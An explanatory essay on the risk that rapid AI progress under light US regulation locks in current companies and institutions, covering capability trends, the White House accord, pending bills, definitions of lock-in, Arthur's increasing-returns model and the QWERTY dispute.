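# Lock-in risk from rapid AI progress under laissez-faire governance

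## The scenario: fast AI progress with little regulation

Lock-in is an event after which an important feature of the long-run future is much less uncertain. Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) worry that AI could cause lock-in, perhaps within decades, without anyone choosing it. In one scenario, AI systems improve very quickly and governments set few rules for the companies that build them. The technologies, institutions and holders of power that happen to be in place when AI becomes very capable might then be very hard to change.

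In this scenario, a handful of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, release stronger models every few months. Hospitals, banks, ministries and armies rebuild their work around those models. Legislators debate bills about systems that the companies have already replaced. By the time a law passes, the companies have customers who cannot easily leave, a lot of money to spend on lobbying, and perhaps informal agreements with one another. None of this requires malice, and the outcome might even be pleasant, but if it is not, people may no longer be able to correct it.

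### The argument

Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. AI progress is fast relative to law-making.
2. Binding rules on building and deploying AI are few.
3. Early leads and early choices therefore harden, because whatever comes first gathers users, money and political weight before anyone can correct it.
4. Companies in this position have reasons to coordinate, that is, to adjust their conduct to one another, openly or tacitly.
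5. Hardened leads and coordination shift the odds among possible futures, so that some become more likely and others less.

The claims that AI progress is fast and regulation is light can already be checked against evidence. It is harder to show that these conditions lead to lock-in, since fast progress can unseat a leader as easily as entrench one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that leads in AI disappear within months, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. This is a real but limited problem for the lock-in argument, because a leader can keep its customers, computing power and access to politicians even as rivals catch up on test scores.

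Regulation can also cause lock-in. A licensing regime may protect the firms that can afford the lawyers, and statutes are hard to repeal. Arguing against light regulation on these grounds therefore requires showing that lock-in is more likely under it than under the alternatives.

### How fast AI is moving

Much of the discussion of speed refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that tests AI models, gives the more common and less demanding definition, a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. That definition leaves out cost, which matters because a system that matched a good engineer at a hundred times her salary would not replace her, and her employer and government would still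 need her cooperation.

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Researchers disagree about whether AI research would accelerate itself in this way. The five premises don't require AGI or an intelligence explosion, only progress too fast for legislators to keep up with. An explosion would, however, leave far less time to correct mistakes.

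The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled humans on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level that the strongest models had already reached. A 50 per cent success rate is also far below the reliability that a hospital needs.

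Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On this measure, progress is steady and not accelerating. But a point on the index doesn't correspond to any particular ability, so a gain of 14 points a year could have a large or small effect on the economy.

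Legislation moves more slowly than AI development. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. ChatGPT appeared before the act was finished, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to the Commission's draft, which had none.

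Suppose a legislature moves much faster and needs two years to get from a bill to a duty in force. The horizon would still grow about thirteenfold at METR's slower doubling time, and nearly three-hundredfold at 89 days per doubling. The higher figure is not very reliable, because it extends a short trend well past the point where METR can measure it, but thirteenfold growth is enough to support the premise.

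### Degrees of laissez-faire

Laissez-faire governance is a regime in which the state sets few binding rules on building or deploying AI and relies on markets, general law and voluntary pledges. It is a matter of degree:

- No rules. Not even liability or fraud law reaches AI companies. This is a limiting case, and no country works this way.
- General law only. Courts and agencies apply contract, liability, consumer protection, competition and export law to AI as they would to anything else.
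- Voluntary pledges. On top of general law, companies promise particular safety measures, and the state attaches no penalty to breaking the promise.
- Binding AI law. A statute gives developers or deployers specific duties and lets someone punish them for failing.

In late 2026, the US federal government relies on voluntary pledges to govern AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, finds that most efforts around the world stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few try to constrain the development of frontier capabilities.

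### The White House accord

The main American pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI in general.) President Donald Trump signed it with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that others, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, came to the White House that day but did not sign.

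The text fits on one page. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
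2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the system, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

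The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord creates no legal duty and carries no penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The accord also leaves open who audits and how. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while checking quite different things. The accord also doesn't include a pacing agreement, a commitment among frontier AI companies to slow capability development until safety work catches up.

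Deadlines were set on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, which now include SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording is weaker for the board committees, which the companies "will aim to" have meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026).

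Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal safety controls. The companies under audit will therefore have a lot of influence over what an audit consists of. There are decent reasons for this, since they know the systems best and no public body has standards ready. But it means the government has asked the industry's main competitors to work out common rules among themselves.

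### Bills in Congress and the fight over state laws

Members of Congress have started writing binding rules but have not finished. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan and hire licensed independent auditors every six months, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also bar states from regulating how companies build models. The audit duties and the freeze on state law would both lapse after three years, so a later Congress would have to decide whether to renew them.

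The sponsors then split the package up to get it through the committees. By mid-September, eleven bills carrying most of it had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act of 23 July, which covers only developers who train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

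Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan has been rewriting that bill, so far without Obernolte's agreement. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit duties where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 dies and must be reintroduced.

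Attempts to override state AI laws go back further but have achieved little more. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Republican leaders gave up on putting a ban into the annual defence bill, and Trump issued Executive Order 14365 instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it cut states with "onerous" ones off from certain broadband funds. By May 2026 several of the order's steps had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, and a White House policy framework published in March did not override any state laws.

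In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, asked for comment on a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these moves is a statute. EPIC argues that the administration has no power to override state law without a statute.

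Meanwhile, states kept passing AI laws, enacting 131 in 2025 out of 1,134 bills introduced, according to an industry association's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Each new law makes it harder to replace state laws with a single national rule. As Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said at a panel in May 2026, "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). This is a small example of early choices, in this case regulations, becoming hard to reverse.

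### Where the regime is not laissez-faire

US states and the European Union do have binding AI laws that apply to the frontier companies. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, after the same industry association had asked him to veto it, and Colorado's governor signed a lighter replacement for the state's 2024 AI act. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier safety. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

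The federal executive has also intervened forcefully when it wanted to. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes three interventions in a single month. Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The administration asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, and export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department rescinded those controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. In August, the White House gathered the large companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, but it kept the rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't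 happy*).

A government with few binding rules on AI can still be powerful. The June episode shows that the executive branch can take a leading product off the market within weeks, even without an AI statute. This weakens the claim that AI moves too fast for government to respond. But when officials impose and lift a control within a month, companies have little basis for planning, and the public has no lasting standard by which to hold anyone accountable. Such controls also reward companies for staying on good terms with whoever holds office.

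### Whether the rules will stay few

Rivalry between countries is one reason for the shortage of rules. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which leads each rival to deregulate because the other might. Trump has used this argument to call for overriding US state laws, warning that China would otherwise catch up easily. Abiri argues that the belief is mistaken even on national security grounds, because the lead a country gains by deregulating does not last. But governments can act on a mistaken belief for a long time, and companies that prefer freedom to accountability have an incentive to encourage it.

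A new Congress could change the American position in 2027. Wilkinson and colleagues are more pessimistic about international rules, and expect rapid progress only after a crisis such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over an AI system. They point to the international nuclear safety norms agreed after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and the bank rules that followed the crash of 2007–08. They argue that crises often produce governance, though not reliably good governance, and that those who are unprepared have it imposed on them. If they are right, rules on AI could go from few to many rather suddenly, and their content would depend heavily on who had already drafted proposals.

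## What it means for something to be locked in

People use "lock-in" for anything from the nuisance of leaving a phone contract to a dictatorship that lasts a million years. Audit standards that AI companies draw up in a hurry might be locked in under one meaning but not another. An argument that switches between meanings can look much stronger than it is.

The idea of defining lock-in by a loss of uncertainty comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They require notable uncertainty beforehand about how a given feature will turn out, and much less afterwards, so that far fewer outcomes remain realistically possible.

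The uncertainty the three authors have in mind is that of a "hyper-informed observer" who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, but who still can't predict things like the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born. Lock-in requires an event that would change this observer's forecast, so a commentator becoming convinced that one company has won the AI race doesn't lock anything in. Ordinary people can be unsure whether a lock-in event has happened, and put the chance at, say, 50 per cent.

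On this definition, lock-in is possible only if the future is not yet settled but could become settled. Either condition could fail. The future may already be settled, perhaps because humanity will die out within a million years whatever it does, or because moral reflection will lead all intelligent life to the same goal. Or the choices of intelligent beings may remain unpredictable forever, in which case the future will never be settled. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that the future is not settled today but could be fairly soon, because institutions run by AGI could hold to fixed values for a very long time. They mostly claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

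### Measuring a loss of uncertainty

Information theory offers a way to put numbers on the definition. The entropy of a set of possible outcomes, measured in bits, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose, for illustration, that four kinds of actor might end up setting the rules for advanced AI: elected governments, a single company, a group of companies, or AI systems themselves. If each has a 25 per cent chance, the entropy is 2 bits. An event that raises one outcome to 91 per cent and cuts the others to 3 per cent each would reduce the entropy to about 0.58 bits, removing 71 per cent of the uncertainty. By contrast, a court case that raised one outcome to 31 per cent and cut the others to 23 per cent each would leave 1.99 bits, almost as much as before.

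Political science has a precedent for this. *Tipping Points* (Lamberson and Page, 2012) defines a tip as a discontinuity between a system's current and future states and proposes reductions in entropy as one way to measure it.

The number of bits depends on how finely one divides the outcomes, and it doesn't reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the four outcomes have values of 0, 10, 90 and 100 on some scale of how good the future is. An event that leaves only the two best outcomes, equally likely, leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and reduces the variance in value from 2,050 to 25. An event that leaves only the best and the worst, equally likely, also leaves 1 bit but raises the variance to 2,500.

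In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control from humans. Variance is arguably the better measure of what people care about, but his figure is a personal estimate and not the result of a model.

### Singletons and global value lock-in

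Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, had earlier counted values as locked in when an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change over time. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, it can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

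Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers not only a world dictatorship but also a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. Its inhabitants could have very different aims, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. Bostrom thought that a singleton could be good or bad, and that surveillance and other security technologies might make it perpetually stable. A bad singleton would be dangerous because there would be no societies outside it. When a state today ruins its economy, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and its reformers can point to countries that do better.

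The singleton definition is clear but too narrow, because it requires a single winner. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count it as lock-in if many independent groups set off to settle space in different directions and can never coordinate again, although this makes a singleton permanently impossible. MacAskill describes another possibility, in which technology favours defenders so strongly that no power can conquer another, and the starting distribution of resources lasts indefinitely. The singleton definition would also be a poor fit for a scenario that involves several AI companies and at least two rival governments.

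*AGI and Lock-in* therefore uses a different notion for values. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. They can still disagree with one another. If three companies and two governments held all the power and none would ever change its aims, this would be global value lock-in with five sets of values, even if everyone else's values stayed as varied as they are now. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman want the condition to last for at least millions of years, though not necessarily forever, and to substantially affect how good the future is.

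### Path dependence

Economic historians use the related concept of path dependence, which means that a later outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. Puffert points out in *Path Dependence* that choices people make under temporary conditions can persist long after those conditions change.

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". He thinks "lock-in" suggests a state that society cannot escape, while in many of the most important cases the people in power could change society but won't. He is also not satisfied with defining lock-in as any state that persists with high probability. A loose standard for "the same state" would include things that nobody would call lock-in, while a strict one would leave out societies that keep changing within a narrow range.

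He considers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best available, but points out that it makes lock-in simply a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp line between the two. His own term covers effects that could easily not have occurred, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change the expected value of the future. The last condition accounts for the stakes, which a count of bits leaves out. "Lock-in" is still the more common word, and it is harmless as long as nobody takes it to mean "impossible to change".

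The past can also matter a lot without affecting the long run. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, distinguishes outcome dependence, in which what happens in a given period depends on the past, from equilibrium dependence, in which the long-run distribution of outcomes does too. Lock-in requires equilibrium dependence, but Page notes that the available evidence often shows only outcome dependence. For example, a study showing that today's leading AI company owes its position to a lucky decision in 2020 would be little evidence that the decision will still matter in 2120.

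### What lock-in is not

A dominant company can look locked in when it isn't. In a hypothetical market with two AI companies, the leader has an 80 per cent chance each year of staying ahead. This is a simple Markov model, in which a system moves between states with given probabilities; *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) uses such models to formally define the concepts in its title. Today's leader will probably lead next year, but its chance of leading is only 54 per cent in five years and 50.3 per cent in ten. This calculation doesn't hold if a real company's chance of staying ahead rises the longer it leads, but a high market share alone doesn't show that this is happening.

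High switching costs can cause lock-in but are not the same thing. A hospital that has rebuilt its records and training around one company's models would have to spend a lot to leave, but it can do so if the models get bad enough, and a rival might offer to pay. Economists often call such situations lock-in, though. Page, for instance, calls a choice locked in when it is better than the alternatives only because everyone else has made it. His example is English in American business and law, where no firm would gain if it alone switched to Portuguese. But everyone could in principle switch together, so this kind of lock-in can end if people find a way to coordinate.

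Something can also persist without being locked in. People will continue to need sleep, but that was never in doubt. A weak government may survive a series of crises by luck, even though the observer never had reason to expect it to.

Lock-in is different from irreversibility, the concept it is most easily confused with. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, it can't take them back. But this may make it less certain who will hold power, because anyone can now build on the model. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) similarly lists irreversibility separately from abruptness and self-perpetuation, and allows for tipping points that are gradual or reversible.

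Some definitions of lock-in rely on irreversibility. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines it as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord writes of key aspects of civilisation's future that are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that such a definition requires deciding who has which options. For example, people might build AI systems to run a country and design them to dislike changing its laws. The systems could change the laws but would never want to. It isn't clear whether change would then be impossible, but it would clearly be very unlikely.

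### What "early" adds

The worry about fast AI progress is that lock-in will come too early. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that the definition alone doesn't capture this. It doesn't distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess about how society should look from the considered view of a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though still willing to. The observer could be equally sure of the outcome in both cases.

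Lock-in is early when it happens before people have the knowledge or the procedures to choose well. A society that permanently fixed the legal status of AI systems before anyone knew whether such systems can suffer would be acting too early, whether in 2030 or 2130. One practical test is whether the people making a decision expect to learn something soon that could change their minds.

Procedures matter because knowledge may not reach or sway the people who decide. For example, the public has no formal say in the minimum standards that companies are drawing up under the White House accord. If those standards somehow lasted for centuries, they would be a clear case of early lock-in, but they are much more likely to be rewritten within a few years.

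Page also uses the term "early path dependence" to mean that random outcomes near the start of a process shift the odds of everything that follows. A wise and well-informed first choice could have the same effect.

### Hard cases

Even human extinction, a standard example of lock-in, would lock in only some features of the future. It would make the absence of humans permanent but leave a great deal of uncertainty about the values of whoever came next. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another intelligent species would probably build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that remain. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent. If each chance were exactly half, there would be a three in four chance that someone would take our place.

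Suppose that either the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after building superintelligent AI, and that its system of government then keeps changing. MacAskill wants to count this as lock-in even though no regime persists, because which country wins could affect how good the future is over the long run. He is right if American and Chinese dominance lead to different ranges of outcomes. But if the changes are large enough, both might eventually lead to the same range, in which case the winner would have mattered for centuries but not in the long run. So calling it lock-in requires a reason to think that some of the difference would last.

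A simpler case is a ruler who could change course but never will. If lock-in means irreversibility, nothing is locked in, because the ruler could issue new orders tomorrow. Under the uncertainty definition, the ruler's policies are locked in once the observer can be confident that no such orders will come. For intermediate cases, where the ruler might still change their mind, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe the policies as stable in the face of everything except that person's decisions. For the ruler's subjects, this may differ little from full lock-in.

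An economy can be locked into a cycle of boom and bust. An observer is then almost sure that the cycle will continue, but still can't predict whether a given year in the distant future will bring a boom. Page allows for such cases by defining a long-run equilibrium as a stable distribution of outcomes over time, which doesn't require the outcomes to stop changing.

A constitution that legislators can amend but rarely do is the hardest case to classify. The United States has amended its constitution 27 times in more than two centuries. MacAskill suggests that the founders may have made some of their values last for an extremely long time. This would happen if the country won the race to superintelligence and AI then enforced institutions based on those values. Otherwise, the constitution is more like legal precedent as Page describes it. Courts give weight to past decisions but sometimes overturn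 them, so early decisions bias later ones without determining them.

Whether such a constitution is locked in depends on the time scale. If the chance of fundamental change is 1 per cent a year, the constitution has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a decade, a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

### What the definition leaves vague

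Nobody has said how far uncertainty has to fall for something to count as locked in. This is probably the least serious kind of vagueness. People can agree that 0.58 bits is much less than 2 without agreeing on a cut-off, and they can compare two policies by how much each reduces uncertainty about the future.

There may also be no particular moment when lock-in happens. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out, a dominant institution could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to become more stable. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a government that is secure for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. The decisive event could be the first step, which might look ordinary at the time.

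The time horizon is a bigger problem. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, an institution's annual risk of ending has to be about one in ten million. The evidence about AI companies, such as their dependent customers and their lobbying, concerns years or at most decades, so it doesn't support a claim about millions of years. Someone making the argument could claim only that some arrangements may be hard to change for a few decades, which would be bad enough if the arrangements were harmful. To claim more, they would have to explain how AI would turn decades of advantage into something much longer, which requires more speculative assumptions about AGI.

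Finally, because the hyper-informed observer does not exist, real people have to estimate what such an observer would predict. They will disagree, partly because those who benefit from an arrangement have an interest in calling it temporary. This makes it hard to establish that lock-in has already happened. It is easier to support the claim that a particular change makes a bad arrangement more likely to last. The premise that hardened leads and coordination shift the odds among possible futures is a claim of this kind, so it is still usable even though "lock-in" is vague, provided that anyone who uses it states the time horizon.

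### Lock-in that people might want

Lock-in, as defined here, can be good or bad. Democracy, basic human rights and a ban on weapons of mass destruction can survive in the long run only if something keeps them stable. Some disasters are so bad that people want to prevent them from happening even once, so the ban can never lapse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that some stability may be necessary to prevent worse values from being locked in later.

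Every group can reason this way, however. MacAskill notes that failing to lock in one's own values might even seem reckless, given the risk that fascists could one day take over. A fascist could say the same about liberal democracy. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a libertarian group that tries to create very long-lasting constraints against interfering with individual freedom. So light regulation could itself be locked in by people who sincerely believe they are keeping the future open.

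*AGI and Lock-in* suggests making institutions stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. The result would be a revisable order, meaning a political and economic order that keeps the practical ability to change its own course. Elections and the freedom to criticise would be very hard to abolish, so that people could change almost everything else. But someone would have to decide, with today's knowledge, which sources of change to protect. Building such an order might also require some of the methods a dictator would use to fix much more in place.

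## How technologies get locked in

A technology can become hard to displace without anyone setting out to protect it. Economists usually explain this by increasing returns, meaning that a technology or firm becomes more attractive or productive as more people use it. A coding assistant with a million users has more plug-ins and tutorials than one with a thousand, so the next programmer has a reason to choose it even if she prefers the smaller one.

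Whether early leads in AI become hard to reverse depends largely on whether AI has increasing returns, and how large they are. The best-known model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Arthur concluded that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not the best available, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies will not easily displace it.

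### Arthur's model

Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. There are two equally common kinds of adopter, R and S. R-adopters prefer A and S-adopters prefer B, but each earlier adopter of a technology makes it more valuable to both kinds. Each adopter chooses the technology that is worth more to them when they arrive, and keeps it.

Suppose that adopters value their favourite at 10 and the other technology at 7, a preference gap of 3, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.5. With nA and nB for the number of people who have already chosen each technology, the values are:

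| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | 10 + 0.5 nA | 7 + 0.5 nB |
| S-adopter | 7 + 0.5 nA | 10 + 0.5 nB |

At first everyone follows their own taste. Each R-adopter raises A's lead over B by one, and each S-adopter lowers it by one. The next adopter is equally likely to be either type, so the lead follows a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets a dollar on each toss of a fair coin.

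An S-adopter chooses A over B when 7 + 0.5 nA is greater than 10 + 0.5 nB, which happens when A's lead is greater than 6. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general rule that the lead must exceed the preference gap divided by the network gain, here 3 / 0.5. Leads are whole numbers, so the barrier is at 7. Once A leads by 7, both kinds of adopter choose A and each choice lengthens the lead, so B never gains another adopter. The same happens to A if B leads by 7.

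The walk is certain to end at one of the two barriers. Thirteen adopters of the same type in a row would take it to a barrier from any starting point between them, and with an unlimited supply of adopters, such a run is certain to occur eventually.

It is also easy to work out how long this takes on average. If the lead is d, the next arrival changes its square to either (d + 1)² or (d − 1)², and the average of those two is d² + 1. The squared lead therefore grows by one per adoption on average. At the barrier it is 49, so the market locks in after 49 adoptions on average. If each earlier adopter adds 1 instead of 0.5, the barrier is at 4 and the average falls to 16. (At a lead of exactly 6, or 3 in the second case, one kind of adopter is indifferent. These figures assume that such people stick with their favourite. If they toss a coin, the averages are 41 and 12.)

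A small head start makes a technology much more likely to win. A technology that starts three adoptions ahead wins 71 per cent of the time with barriers at 7 and 87.5 per cent of the time with barriers at 4.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Arthur (1983) points out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which presents an earlier version of the model, that this can happen even when everyone has the same tastes. Suppose A is worth 10 at the start and gains 0.1 per adopter, while B is worth 9 and gains 0.5. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after her. But the fourth adopter would have been better off with B if the first three had also chosen it. After a hundred adoptions A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 59 with the same number.

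Governments could in principle pay people to choose the losing technology. In the example with two kinds of adopter, winning an S-adopter back to B takes a subsidy of just over 0.5 when A leads by 7, and more than 47 when A leads by 100. Arthur notes that small subsidies achieve nothing at that stage, while large ones may drive out the leader and lock in its rival.

The model doesn't always produce lock-in, though. If the benefits of a larger network level off, the two technologies can share the market. In the example, a network bonus capped at 2.5 could not overcome a preference gap of 3, so S-adopters would keep choosing B. Several of Arthur's other assumptions fit AI badly. His adopters can't switch later, and nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. But many AI customers can leave at the end of the month, and an AI company can cut prices to win customers from a leader.

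### What speed changes

In Arthur's model, the value of a technology depends on how many people have adopted it, not on when they did. Faster adoption therefore shortens the time before lock-in without changing the number of adoptions it takes. For example, 49 adoptions take about four years at one a month, but seven weeks at one a day.

In the slower market, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law has about a 70 per cent chance of finding the contest still open when the law takes effect. In the faster market, 730 adoptions have taken place by then, and the chance is practically zero. The law would then have to undo a settled outcome, which is much more expensive than tipping an unsettled one.

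But fast progress also brings new technologies that can displace the incumbent. Suppose the contest ended after 49 adoptions, with 28 for A and 21 for B. A's network is then worth 14 to the next customer. To win that customer, a newcomer with no users must exceed A's quality by more than 14, and the required advantage grows with each further adoption until the network gain levels off. If the newcomer can use A's plug-ins and read A's files, the required advantage is much smaller.

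Existing users also face switching costs. According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, they will switch only if the present value of the gain from the new technology exceeds those costs.

If adoption and improvement speed up by the same factor, the same events happen in the same order, only faster. Incumbents are no safer than before, and the main disadvantage falls on the legislature, which has less time to act. Acceleration strengthens incumbents only if adoption speeds up more than improvement does. This has to be checked separately for models, chips and the other parts of the industry, because they change at very different rates.

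Arthur's model also omits people's reactions to the prospect of lock-in. For example, a buyer who sees one supplier pulling ahead may deliberately give some business to another. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises two scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe for a similar omission, because they include only feedback that makes matters worse.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) argued that typing had become locked into an inferior layout. AcaWiki's summary of the paper lists three conditions he thought responsible: typists' skills had to match the machines in offices, a layout became cheaper to support as more people used it, and the investment in learning it was hard to reverse.

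The rival layout was the Dvorak Simplified Keyboard, patented in 1936. According to David, US Navy experiments found that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days (quoted in Jane Takes on History, *Battle of the Keys*, 2021). If this was right, employers had ignored a very profitable investment for decades.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reexamined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. They were suspicious of the Navy's results because August Dvorak was himself a naval officer and an expert on time-and-motion studies. They also cited a 1956 test for the US General Services Administration, in which typists retrained on Dvorak did no better than QWERTY typists who got extra practice. *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) uses the case against QWERTY's inferiority to dispute the broader idea that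 markets often get stuck with bad choices and so can't be trusted.

Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, thinks the dispute is about a particular kind of path dependence, where people later regret an outcome they could have avoided at the time. This is a demanding test, because a keyboard layout that turned out badly for reasons nobody could have known in 1873 would fail it. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David replies that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than his critics presume, and usually different.

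*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) goes further than Liebowitz and Margolis and argues that QWERTY was close to the best possible layout for the machines of its day. In early typewriters, neighbouring typebars (the metal strips that carry the letters) tended to jam when a typist used them in quick succession. The inventors gave neighbouring typebars to letters that rarely occur together in English. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, pairs of letters with neighbouring typebars occur 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times if the same machine used the Dvorak layout.

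This is good evidence that QWERTY was no accident, but it doesn't show that QWERTY is still the best layout, since computer keyboards have no typebars. Arthur thought that real cases of lock-in most often arise when people adopt a technology for sound reasons and conditions change after their habits and equipment have come to depend on it. His other examples include the programming language FORTRAN.

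Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right that QWERTY does little harm today. Anyone can now switch their own computer to another layout in a minute, without waiting for an employer or a manufacturer. If the gains were anything like what David claimed, far more people who type for a living would have switched. So QWERTY is a good example of a standard that outlived its original purpose, but not of a very harmful one. This doesn't refute Arthur's model, but it means a critic of AI markets has to show that a better alternative exists, not just that one product dominates.

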